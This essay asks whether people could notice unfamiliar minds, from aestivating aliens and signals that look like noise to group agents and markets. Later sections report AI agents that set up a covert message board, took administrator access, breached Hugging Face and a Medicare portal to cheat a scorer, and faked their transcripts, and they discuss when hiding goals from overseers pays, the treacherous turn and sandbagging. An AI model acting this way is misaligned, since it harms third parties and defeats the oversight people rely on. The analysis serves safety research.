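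Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that a civilisation might also save energy by waiting. The background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin and will cool to around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin as the universe expands. Because the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Advanced civilisations may therefore be "aestivating", or lying dormant as some animals do through a hot summer, which would explain why we see no sign of them.

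Bennett and colleagues reply that the calculation assumes a civilisation must dump its waste heat into the background radiation, when it could use ordinary matter instead. Heat flowing from a hot lump of matter to a colder one can drive an engine that erases memory. The entropy, or disorder, removed from the memory ends up in the colder lump, and this can continue until both lumps are at the same temperature. If the engine is reversible, the number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two lumps were from that final state, not on the temperature of space. The universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium, so a civilisation could use it now and lose nothing by not waiting.

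They agree that waiting would help once all the matter within reach had settled to a single temperature. A store of matter at *r* times the temperature of space could then power a number of erasures proportional to

*r* − 1 − ln *r*

so waiting until *r* was 1,000 instead of 10 would allow about 150 times as many. But a civilisation would get to that stage only after taking control of everything it could reach and using it up, which would hardly go unnoticed. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model leaves out much of what an expanding universe would do, and that the benefit of waiting might not survive a more realistic one.

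A mind could still be waiting for some other reason. We can test the hypothesis, though, because a mind saving energy for the distant future should try to prevent waste in the meantime. Stars are burning fuel and radiating the energy into empty space. If a waiting mind could put them out with little energy, the fact that they still shine is evidence against such a mind, at least in the regions we can see.

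### Signals that look like noise

Communication might be harder to recognise than heat. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that an efficiently coded message looks random to anyone who doesn't know the code. Suppose a language has four letters that occur independently: A half the time, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. Each letter could be written with two binary digits, but writing them as 0, 10, 110 and 111 takes only 1.75 digits per letter on average, because the most common letter has the shortest code. The digits of the shorter version are distributed exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The best code leaves no pattern in the digits, because a sender could use any pattern to shorten the message further.

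Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extend this to light and radio waves. They ask how a sender with a fixed average amount of energy can transmit the most information. Shannon's formula for information is the same as the physicist's formula for entropy, so the problem has a known solution. The average number of photons of energy *ε* in each possible state should be

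1 ÷ (e^(*ε*/*kT*) − 1)

which is also the formula for radiation from a warm object in equilibrium, known as black-body radiation. The sender's power determines the apparent temperature *T*. To someone without the code, the most efficient possible signal would look like the glow of something warm.

Lachmann and colleagues describe this as a thought experiment and do not show how anyone could build the transmitter. To read such a signal, the receiver also has to measure the direction or position of each arriving photon very precisely. Most receivers record only a photon's energy, arrival time and perhaps polarisation. The best signal for these receivers has a different spectrum, which levels off at low frequencies, where the spectrum of an ordinary warm object keeps falling. The same is true of a broadcast to listeners whose position the sender doesn't know. An astronomer could therefore tell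 an ideal broadcast from a star by its spectrum, without decoding it.

Conditions in interstellar space would also make it harder for a signal to pass as heat. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) points out that gas and dust between the stars absorb some frequencies more than others. An efficient sender would leave out the heavily absorbed frequencies, which would give the signal's spectrum sharp edges where a natural source fades gradually. Spreading a signal over the whole spectrum may not be worth the effort, since a narrow laser beam can already carry a great deal of information. A transmitter whose signal looks like heat would also still give off waste heat.

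If a signal matched natural radiation in every respect, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and nobody could learn anything from it without the code. But this is a claim about the best possible signal, and senders may have other priorities. A sender who wanted strangers to notice would send something that nature cannot produce. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) gives two examples. A natural source cannot brighten and fade faster than light can cross it, so a flash lasting a billionth of a second would have to come from a region about 30 centimetres across. The motion of atoms in a gas also spreads their radiation over a range of frequencies. For hydrogen at 100 kelvin, the radio line at 1,420 megahertz is spread over about 10,000 hertz, so a line one hertz wide would be a very good sign of a transmitter.

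### Computation without a purpose

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that there is no sharp line between purposeful computation and natural processes. One of his main examples is rule 110, a fixed rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, yet with the right starting row the system can carry out any computation that a computer can. Wolfram proposes that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is equally sophisticated in what it computes. If he is right, a turbulent cloud of gas computes at the same level as a brain, and an observer could not identify a mind by how complex its activity looks.

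Looking for simple regularity doesn't work either, because natural objects can produce it. When astronomers in Cambridge picked up radio pulses every 1.3 seconds in 1967, they half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". The source was a spinning neutron star, the first known pulsar.

Wolfram's principle is a conjecture. It would be weakened if many complicated natural processes turned out to be incapable of general computation, but this is very hard to establish for something like a storm. Even if the principle is true, it concerns what a system could compute from a suitable starting arrangement, not what it is computing now, so a cloud that could in principle run a chess program isn't playing chess. The cloud also doesn't find another way to the same result when its first route is blocked, which is the behaviour the perturbation tests are meant to detect. Wolfram gives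 good reason not to treat complexity as a sign of mind, but an observer can still ask whether assuming a goal predicts the cloud's behaviour better than assuming a mechanism.

### Minds mistaken for laws of physics

Scharf, who wondered whether people could miss life that moves very slowly, has also suggested that we might mistake a mind for part of physics. *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (Nautilus, 2016) begins with dark matter, unseen material that makes up about 27 percent of the universe's mass and energy, compared with about 5 percent for ordinary matter. Scharf suggests that advanced life might have moved into it to escape exploding stars. The expansion of the universe began to accelerate about five billion years ago, and he imagines that living things sped it up to cool their surroundings and get rid of waste heat more easily. Finally, he suggests that life might be built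 into the behaviour of particles and fields, in which case physicists are describing it when they write down the laws of nature.

Lem had the last idea much earlier, in "The New Cosmogony", a story in *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), his collection of pieces about imaginary books. In the story, an invented physicist gives a Nobel lecture. He explains that civilisations billions of years old have been altering the laws of physics as moves in a game, and that the laws we observe are the current state of that game. Limits such as the speed of light help stop the players from forming alliances. People search the stars for ancient civilisations and find none because the physics they use to search is the civilisations' work.

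Some of these suggestions are easier to test than others. Life made of dark matter would need particles that can form complex structures. Most cosmologists think that dark-matter particles interact only through gravity and the weak nuclear force, in which case they would drift in featureless clouds. If experiments confirmed this, that would be strong evidence against minds made of dark matter. If they found that the particles exert other forces on each other, such minds would become possible, but not necessarily likely. The timing of the acceleration is weak evidence for a mind, because a constant dark energy would also make the expansion accelerate once matter had thinned out enough.

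The idea that a mind made the laws of nature is much harder to test. It fits the laws we have, but it would fit almost any others just as well, so finding that gravity weakens with the square of distance does not support it. Assuming that somebody wants the planets to move as they do would not improve our predictions, just as it would not for a falling stone.

In a second article, *Will Alien Life Be Recognizable?* (Nautilus, 2016), Scharf calls his proposal a musing, not a theory. He suggests that a mind embedded in physics might give itself away through mistakes or inconsistencies, such as constants of nature that vary from place to place or over time. Physicists look for such changes, and comparisons of atomic clocks have found no drift larger than about one part in 10¹⁷ a year in the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. This counts against players still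 changing that constant quickly, but not those who finished long ago. Even if physicists did find a drift, they would rightly look first for a deeper law to explain it.

In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that we can foresee what a civilisation millions of years ahead of us would need or build. She thinks such a civilisation might blend in with nature, and that we may need our own superintelligent machines to recognise it. This is a good reason not to assume that every advanced mind builds Dyson spheres. But if a search for one kind of trace fails, the possibility of stranger traces is not evidence that they exist.

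Scharf compares us to ants that have lived in the cracks of a house for thousands of generations and cannot tell that another species built it. The ants would learn little from the walls, which stay the same whatever they do. A crack that somebody refilled each time the ants reopened it would be a better clue. The equivalent for us would be seeing a law of physics restored after we broke it, but nobody has seen this happen or knows how to break one.

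## Whether we could notice a mind of which we were parts

Scharf's ants only live inside something that others built, but people could be parts of a larger mind, as cells are parts of a body. That mind could consist of people, institutions or whole ecosystems. Its actions would reach us as ordinary events, such as a job offer, a rise in the rent or a new law. We could usually explain each event by what particular people wanted, but that would not rule out a larger goal. Dennett's Martians can similarly explain everything on Wall Street by following particles, yet miss what the brokers want.

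### What a cell could learn about its body

The biologist Michael Levin thinks that agents made of smaller agents are everywhere in nature. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) compares agents by the most distant events, in space and time, that they can measure and try to influence. A tick deals only with what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can get it to care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. People plan decades ahead, and some worry about the death of the Sun. Levin uses "goal" as an engineer would, to mean a state that a feedback system works to reach, so even a very simple agent can have one.

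An agent can contain others with much smaller goals. Experimenters have moved the developing eyes and jaws of tadpoles to the wrong places, and the animals still grew largely normal frog faces. The organs travelled along unusual paths and stopped once the face was right. The tissue reached the same outcome by a new route, as the perturbation tests require, although no single cell can measure a face. Many cells also die long before the organ they help to maintain.

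In an interview with the podcast Musing Mind, Levin asks whether a part could ever discover that it belonged to a system with larger goals. A rock climber rubs skin cells off his palms without giving them a thought, and no cell could work out what climbing is. Levin also imagines being one unit in an artificial neural network that somebody is training to recognise cats. The unit might notice that picking out eyes brings a reward, but it would have no idea what a cat is. He suspects that a theorem like Gödel's prevents a part from understanding the goals of its whole, though he says he can't prove it. (Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.)

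It seems that a part can sometimes know the goals of the whole it belongs to. An accountant at a car company knows that the company is trying to make money from cars. A part can't hold a complete description of a whole far more complicated than itself, but a goal can be much simpler than the system pursuing it. The accountant can also read the company's plans and compare it with other companies, whereas a cell in a tadpole's eye can only respond to its surroundings. We would be more like the cell if the larger mind's goals depended on concepts we lacked, or if it acted too slowly for anyone to notice.

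### When a group's judgement differs from its members'

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that asking a group's members can be the wrong way to find out what the group thinks. They build on a voting problem that Pettit described in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells a version in which three employees consider giving up some pay to make their workplace safer. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and they can afford the loss.

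| | Serious danger? | Would it work? | Affordable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote directly on the pay sacrifice, they reject it by 3 to 0. But each of the three conditions passes by 2 to 1 when they vote on it separately, so their own rule commits them to the sacrifice. A group that always followed the majority would therefore contradict itself. List and Pettit conclude that a group can stay consistent only if it sometimes holds a judgement that most of its members reject, and that such a group can be an agent in its own right.

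The problem can be very common in larger groups. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of accepting each condition, all independently. On average, only about 22 percent (0.6³) accept all three, so a majority for the sacrifice is almost impossible. Yet there is about a 94 percent chance that all three conditions get a majority.

The members' votes still determine the result, and the members may vote strategically. If employee 1 foresees the sacrifice, she can prevent it by voting that the danger isn't serious. Someone who treated the group as a single agent, without knowing her motives, would wonder why it had changed its mind about the danger. A rule for counting votes is also enough to separate a group's judgement from its members' judgements without making the group any cleverer, as with the three employees, so the separation is no sign of a superintelligence.

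### Whether the United States is conscious

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped develop the idea of strange intelligence, argues for group consciousness in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). His argument starts from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious, and he argues that they should also accept consciousness in aliens that behave much as we do but have very different bodies, such as creatures with millions of insects in their heads instead of nerve cells. If separate insects can make up a conscious mind, it seems arbitrary to say that separate people can't. The United States takes in information, responds to its surroundings and issues reports about itself, so he concludes that it is probably conscious too.

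The argument is conditional, and Schwitzgebel (2012), in *New Paper in Draft*, left open whether to accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a relevant difference between nations and aliens, or distrust this way of doing philosophy. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looks for such a difference, suggesting roughly that a group is not conscious if it works as it does because its members think about the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this proposal may not exclude every real group, that it makes a nation's consciousness depend oddly on details inside its citizens, and that it looks designed to avoid the conclusion.

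As with Lem's ocean, we can ask whether the United States has goals without settling whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel uses its sophisticated goal-directed behaviour as part of his evidence that it is conscious. Diplomats predict American foreign policy by treating the country as wanting things, and they could not work out what it wants just from proof that it is conscious.

### Intelligence on a planetary scale

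Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, propose that cognitive activity can operate across an entire planet. The University of Rochester, where Frank works, reports that they call this a thought experiment. Living things have long changed Earth's air and oceans in ways that affect which living things survive. People now change the planet too, but Frank and colleagues regard our technology as immature because it damages the conditions it depends on. On a planet with mature technology, the inhabitants' collective knowledge would help keep it habitable.

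Briggs, in *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, objects to the example of slime moulds that find their way through mazes, because he thinks the moulds only follow an algorithm. Computer programs also follow algorithms, so this objection would rule out any intelligent program. A better objection is that a system can regulate itself without having a purpose. When Earth warms, rain and rock react faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. This could also happen on a lifeless planet with rain.

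Living things can also regulate a planet without foresight. In Daisyworld, Andrew Watson and James Lovelock's 1983 model, black daisies warm their surroundings and white daisies cool them. As the planet's sun brightens, the white daisies spread and the temperature stays nearly constant. The model could even pass the test of the mouse on the ice, after a delay. If the colours swapped their effects, the black daisies would spread instead, but only because the white ones were already growing too hot.

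Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, say that a system has a goal whenever treating it as goal-directed helps people predict and control it. They distinguish this from having a purpose, which requires an agent that can think about its own goals. By these definitions, Daisyworld could have a goal but no purpose. A response to a danger that had not yet done harm would be better evidence of a planetary mind. If people deflected an asteroid years before it was due to hit, Earth would in a sense have protected itself. But people's wish to survive would explain this, so we would not need to suppose that the planet wanted anything.

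### Tests open to a part

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a collective agent in a way that a member of the group could use. A group counts as a collective agent if its behaviour can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The main example is a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part has the goal of maximising reward, but the program as a whole acts as if it did.

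Someone inside a group could disturb it and see whether it compensates, or check whether it produces outcomes that its members don't want. One person can rarely disturb a whole economy, but strikes, wars and bankruptcies often do. An insider can also ask other members why they acted as they did, which nobody can do with a tadpole's cells.

Either test can give a false alarm. A hundred boats might overfish a bay even though every crew would prefer the fleet to catch less. If one boat stays in port, the others catch most of the fish it leaves behind. The fleet then seems to be defending an outcome that nobody wants, but each crew is only trying to earn a living. The main rival explanation to a mind made of people is therefore that many people are pursuing their own goals. To rule it out, an observer would need to find compensation that these goals don't explain, such as crews making up the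 missing catch even when they lost money by doing so.

The tests would also be events inside the larger mind. If it could influence what its members chose to investigate, it might prevent a revealing test, and this would look to them like a lack of interest or funding.

### A company and a market

A company usually passes the disturbance test. When employees leave, it hires others, and when a factory burns down, it can move production elsewhere. It can also respond before a disturbance arrives. In 2016 the British government announced a tax on sugary drinks that would start two years later, and many manufacturers cut the sugar before the tax began. Natural selection could not have produced this response, because the old recipes had not yet cost the companies anything in tax.

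Comparing the outcome with what the members want reveals less. Many employees would prefer higher wages to higher profits, but the owners want the profits, and the managers who changed the recipes answer to the owners. The goals of a few people explain most of what the company does. Treating the company as an agent in its own right helps more when its procedures produce a decision that none of the directors wanted, as in Pettit's example. In either case, the employees can usually recognise that the company has a goal, even if they disagree about what it is.

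A market also compensates for some disturbances. Suppose buyers want 100 − *P* tonnes of wheat at a price of *P*, and each of ten farms sells *P*/10 tonnes. Supply equals demand at a price of 50, and the farms sell 50 tonnes. If one farm closes, the new price satisfies

100 − *P* = 0.9*P*

which gives a price of about 52.6 and total sales of about 47.4 tonnes. The closed farm used to sell 5 tonnes, and the other nine have made up nearly half of that. They grew more because the higher price made it worthwhile, so there is again no need for a larger goal. Wheat prices can also rise on a forecast of drought, before any crop has failed, but the traders' hope of profit explains that.

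It is hard to say what a market's goal would be. In the example, neither the old price nor the old quantity returned. Moving money from one group of buyers to another also changes what a market produces. The economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that the combined demand of many rational people need not look like that of any single rational person. So a market often fails the test that a company passes, because no single stable set of wants predicts what it does.

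Levin suggests in the Musing Mind interview that researchers could try to train models of economies, as they have done with networks of genes, which he says turned out to be capable of several kinds of learning. If a model of a market learned from rewards and punishments in a way that its traders' own learning could not explain, that would be much better evidence than a change in price. Levin said he had long wanted to try training such a model but had not done so.

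### More capable or only larger

*Group Agency* and Levin's account of nested goals both address whether a whole has aims of its own, but neither shows that it is good at achieving them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between the goals and the capabilities that can emerge in a group. A market can coordinate millions of people who know nothing about each other, even though it has no clear goal. A company can build an airliner, which no one person could do. At these tasks, both are far more capable than an individual.

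A superintelligence, though, would have to be more capable in practically every field, and some problems are hard to divide among many people. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won. A company can hire someone like Kasparov, but then it plays chess only as well as he does, and a market can't play at all. Companies and markets are much better than a person at certain things, but neither is far more capable in general.

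We might notice a far more capable collective mind if it solved problems that none of its members could solve or explain. This would be uncertain evidence, because people can also arrive at such solutions by trial and error over generations. Some peoples of the Amazon, for example, remove the cyanide from bitter cassava by scraping, washing and boiling it over several days, a method they developed long before anyone knew what cyanide was.

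## How long AI systems' activity has gone unnoticed

AI systems are easier to study than a mind made of people, because developers usually keep records of what their systems do. In a few recent cases, we know roughly how long a system pursued something before the people affected found out. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the cases are evidence about how well people notice, not about how a far more capable mind would behave. The time until somebody noticed also differs from the time until the public heard, which depends on when a company or government decides to disclose what happened.

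### Persuasion on a Reddit forum

For nearly four months between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to measure how persuasive the models were. For some comments, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. Some comments included an invented life story, such as that of a trauma counsellor. Users of the forum award "deltas" to comments that change their minds, and the researchers' 1,783 comments received 137 of them, or about one for every 13 comments.

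Users thought people had written the comments. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum raised a concern that an AI had written them. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. We therefore don't know how long users would have taken to notice, but they hadn't noticed after four months.

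The researchers chose the goal and said they checked each comment before posting it, so the models were not acting alone. But the case shows that a single message can reveal little about its author when a person could just as easily have written it. Someone who compared the life stories in an account's comments across threads might have become suspicious, but few people would have had a reason to.

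### Warning signs at OpenAI

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks. It kept many of them in closed environments with little or no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in an internal store meant only for installing software, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.

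An OpenAI team noticed the messages around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. They rebuilt the store, fixed the weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to such incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

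OpenAI's staff had therefore seen traces of the activity several times without grasping what it was leading to. Agents in ExploitGym have to exploit weaknesses in software, so signs of a break-in may have looked like part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts with hindsight that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response, though they are easier to recognise once somebody has picked them out and put them in order.

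Rebuilding the store was also an accidental test of whether the agents' communication would survive a disruption. It erased the messages and blocked some of the agents' old methods, but by 8 July agents were communicating again, through folder names. These agents were new runs of a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so the habit could persist after the earlier agents were gone.

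### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used passwords they had found online and weaknesses in the company's software, and copied private data and code. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through possible alarms, detected the intrusion. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that this had happened "earlier this week". It cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, so it must have noticed the intrusion within three days of its start.

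Hugging Face quickly recognised that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. It reported the incident to the police and thought the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or a freely available model without any. Both possibilities suggest that a person had sent the agents to attack the company, but nobody had.

OpenAI misunderstood the situation too. On 17 July, unaware that its own agents were responsible, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted it to agents breaking into more of its internal systems. Investigators found passwords for Hugging Face in files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the attack to connect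 it to its agents, and it told the public the next day.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads what agents write as they reason, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for.

### Working out what the agents wanted

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' motives. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board during the period they studied, and about 700 joined the attack.

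Each ExploitGym task tells an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more likely than a solved one to come up there by a factor of

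(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This suggests that agents mostly turned to the board when they could not complete their tasks in the intended way.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped its data would show them how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and concluded instead that they had come to steal the answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later report in which Hugging Face gave this conclusion.

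Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent, although the two were often hard to separate. Hugging Face had correctly inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat, but only their reasoning showed why they still wanted more after finding the answers.

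The agents were worried about a check that OpenAI had not set up, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Someone who knew this and saw only their actions would have struggled to explain the attack, which made sense only if the agents believed the check existed. The investigators could identify this false belief because the agents had written it down.

Written reasoning can be misleading, as Anthropic warned in the case of the Claude model that thought it was in a simulation. It is more convincing here because the agents openly described their plans to fake evidence, which they would hardly have done if they were writing to make a good impression. A greater weakness is that people could not read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted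 the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it in harmless terms, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues also did not have time to check the 100 classifications carefully.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was researching public spending on medicine (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent bypassed the site's restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI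 nor the government has found evidence that the agent read patients' records.

The government's systems missed the intrusion, and it is now investigating why. OpenAI found out in mid-August, about eight weeks later, during a review of old activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Nobody seems to have misread the activity at first, because nobody had recognised that it needed explaining.

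OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff read the email the next day and informed the national cyber security agency on 15 September. The public heard on 24 September, 14 weeks after the intrusion, which had gone unnoticed for only the first eight of those weeks. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the authorities a full account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

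| Activity | Began | First noticed | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on Reddit | November 2024 | Not noticed; researchers told moderators in March 2025 | 26 April 2025 |
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team | August 2026 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; linked to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
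| Medicare portal intrusion | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August, by OpenAI | 24 September 2026 |

### What made the activity traceable

In all these cases, somebody could go back to a record. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare intrusion two months later because it had kept logs of its agents' actions. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack had started to tamper with their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All of these were small tests. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two findings may concern different runs.

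More serious tampering might not show up in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues think that if agents had learned to erase their traces completely, there would also be signs of attempts that only partly succeeded. That inference is reasonable for agents that learn by trial and error, but a far more capable mind might need no practice and so leave no failed attempts behind.

The agents tried to deceive the scorer, but they discussed their plans openly on the board and in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found few attempts to mislead people. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human, and none reported it. If a superintelligence had reason to hide, which the next section discusses, investigators could not count on finding its plans written down.

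People could also understand the motives once they had the records, because they know what it is to cheat in a test, look up spending figures or try to change somebody's mind. OpenAI knew which tasks it had given its agents, so it had a good idea of where to start. Even so, the investigators needed an AI system to do most of the reading. A mind whose goals depended on concepts we lack could leave complete records that nobody could interpret.

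### The cases nobody has found

Any list of this kind leaves out unnoticed activity, which makes delays look shorter than they typically are. Suppose AI systems begin ten secret projects every month, and people notice half of them after a week and the other half after three years. At the end of the first year, someone making a list would find nearly 60 projects, all noticed after a week. They might conclude that people notice such projects quickly, even though another 60 were still unnoticed.

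The Medicare case could easily have gone unnoticed. The government missed it, and OpenAI found it only after an alarm about other agents led to a wider search. Such searches give better evidence of how many cases remain undetected than waiting for alarms does, because if a thorough search finds nothing more, there are probably fewer left. OpenAI says it has now reviewed millions of runs for similar behaviour, using methods it improved after the attack. The review could still miss behaviour that the reviewers do not know to look for.

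## Whether such a mind would need us to know of it, and what silence shows

How much a review like OpenAI's can find depends partly on whether the system under review wants people to find it. A mind that knows about us can reveal itself, hide, or act without regard to whether we notice it. Someone who has noticed nothing needs to consider all three possibilities, because silence can be strong evidence against one kind of mind and almost none against another.

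### When hiding pays

A mind has a reason to hide if people who knew about it might interfere, for example by switching it off, changing its goals or competing with it. Hiding pays when

added chance of interference × loss from interference > cost of hiding

The added chance is how much more likely interference becomes once people know about the mind. The downsides of hiding include the effort of removing evidence, the loss of anything the mind can't do without leaving evidence, and the loss of whatever people would have given it if it had made itself known.

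Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that people will switch off an AI system if they know what it wants, and a 10 percent chance if they don't. If the system would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values by being shut down, hiding what it wants prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 units. It should hide if doing so uses up, say, 50 units. Now suppose the system becomes so capable that openness raises the chance of shutdown by only one in 100,000. Hiding then prevents an average loss of only 0.01 units, so it is no longer worthwhile even if it uses up a thousand times less than before, or 0.05 units.

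Growing ability can therefore shrink both the risk of human interference and the resources needed to hide, and the mind's behaviour depends on which shrinks faster. If the risk does, the mind loses its reason to hide and may stop taking account of people at all. But if hiding gets easier faster than the risk falls, the mind may go on hiding for ever because it takes almost no resources. The mind may also have more to lose as its projects grow. If interference would now deprive it of ten million units of resources, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of that makes it worth using up to 100 units on hiding. Bigger projects are also harder to hide, though, if only because they give off more heat. So a mind may, but need not, become indifferent to us as it grows more capable.

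### Hiding until it is safe

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes an AI that hides its goals only for a while. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people come to believe that smarter means safer. Researchers then test a promising general AI in a closed environment. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out. But an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs would also behave well for as long as they could stop it. Once it was strong enough, it would pursue its own goals without warning. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

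*Scheming AIs* (2023) explains why an AI might hide its goals and later stop hiding them. People who discover that an AI has unwanted goals will usually shut it down or modify it, and either would stop it from achieving those goals. Once it has enough power to prevent this, it no longer needs to pretend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares such an AI to the daughters in *King Lear* who profess their love until their father has given them his kingdom.

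The AI may not be lying when it cooperates. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that a weak agent may cooperate because it benefits from trade, then stop once it can take what it wants by force. Before that point, it could honestly say it wanted to cooperate. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, and there is no secret plan for anyone to discover. Later it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

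An AI might hide its goals by failing on purpose. Bostrom suggests that it might not mind being shut down if it expected its engineers to replace it with a system that had similar goals. It could malfunction in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson and made them trust the next system more.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated worlds that contained an observer and rewarded agents for making such a turn. The agents learned by trial and error, and none of them made the turn on its own. The team could easily produce similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or by having an agent imitate examples. The result is weak evidence about how a system would behave if it could reason about who is watching it and what they would do.

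Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that an AI is safe if a treacherous one would behave equally well. If a trustworthy AI always passes and a treacherous one passes 99 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of trustworthiness is only about 1.01. Repeating the test adds little if the treacherous AI recognises it every time. Testers need a test that a treacherous AI would probably fail, perhaps one that convinces it nobody is watching.

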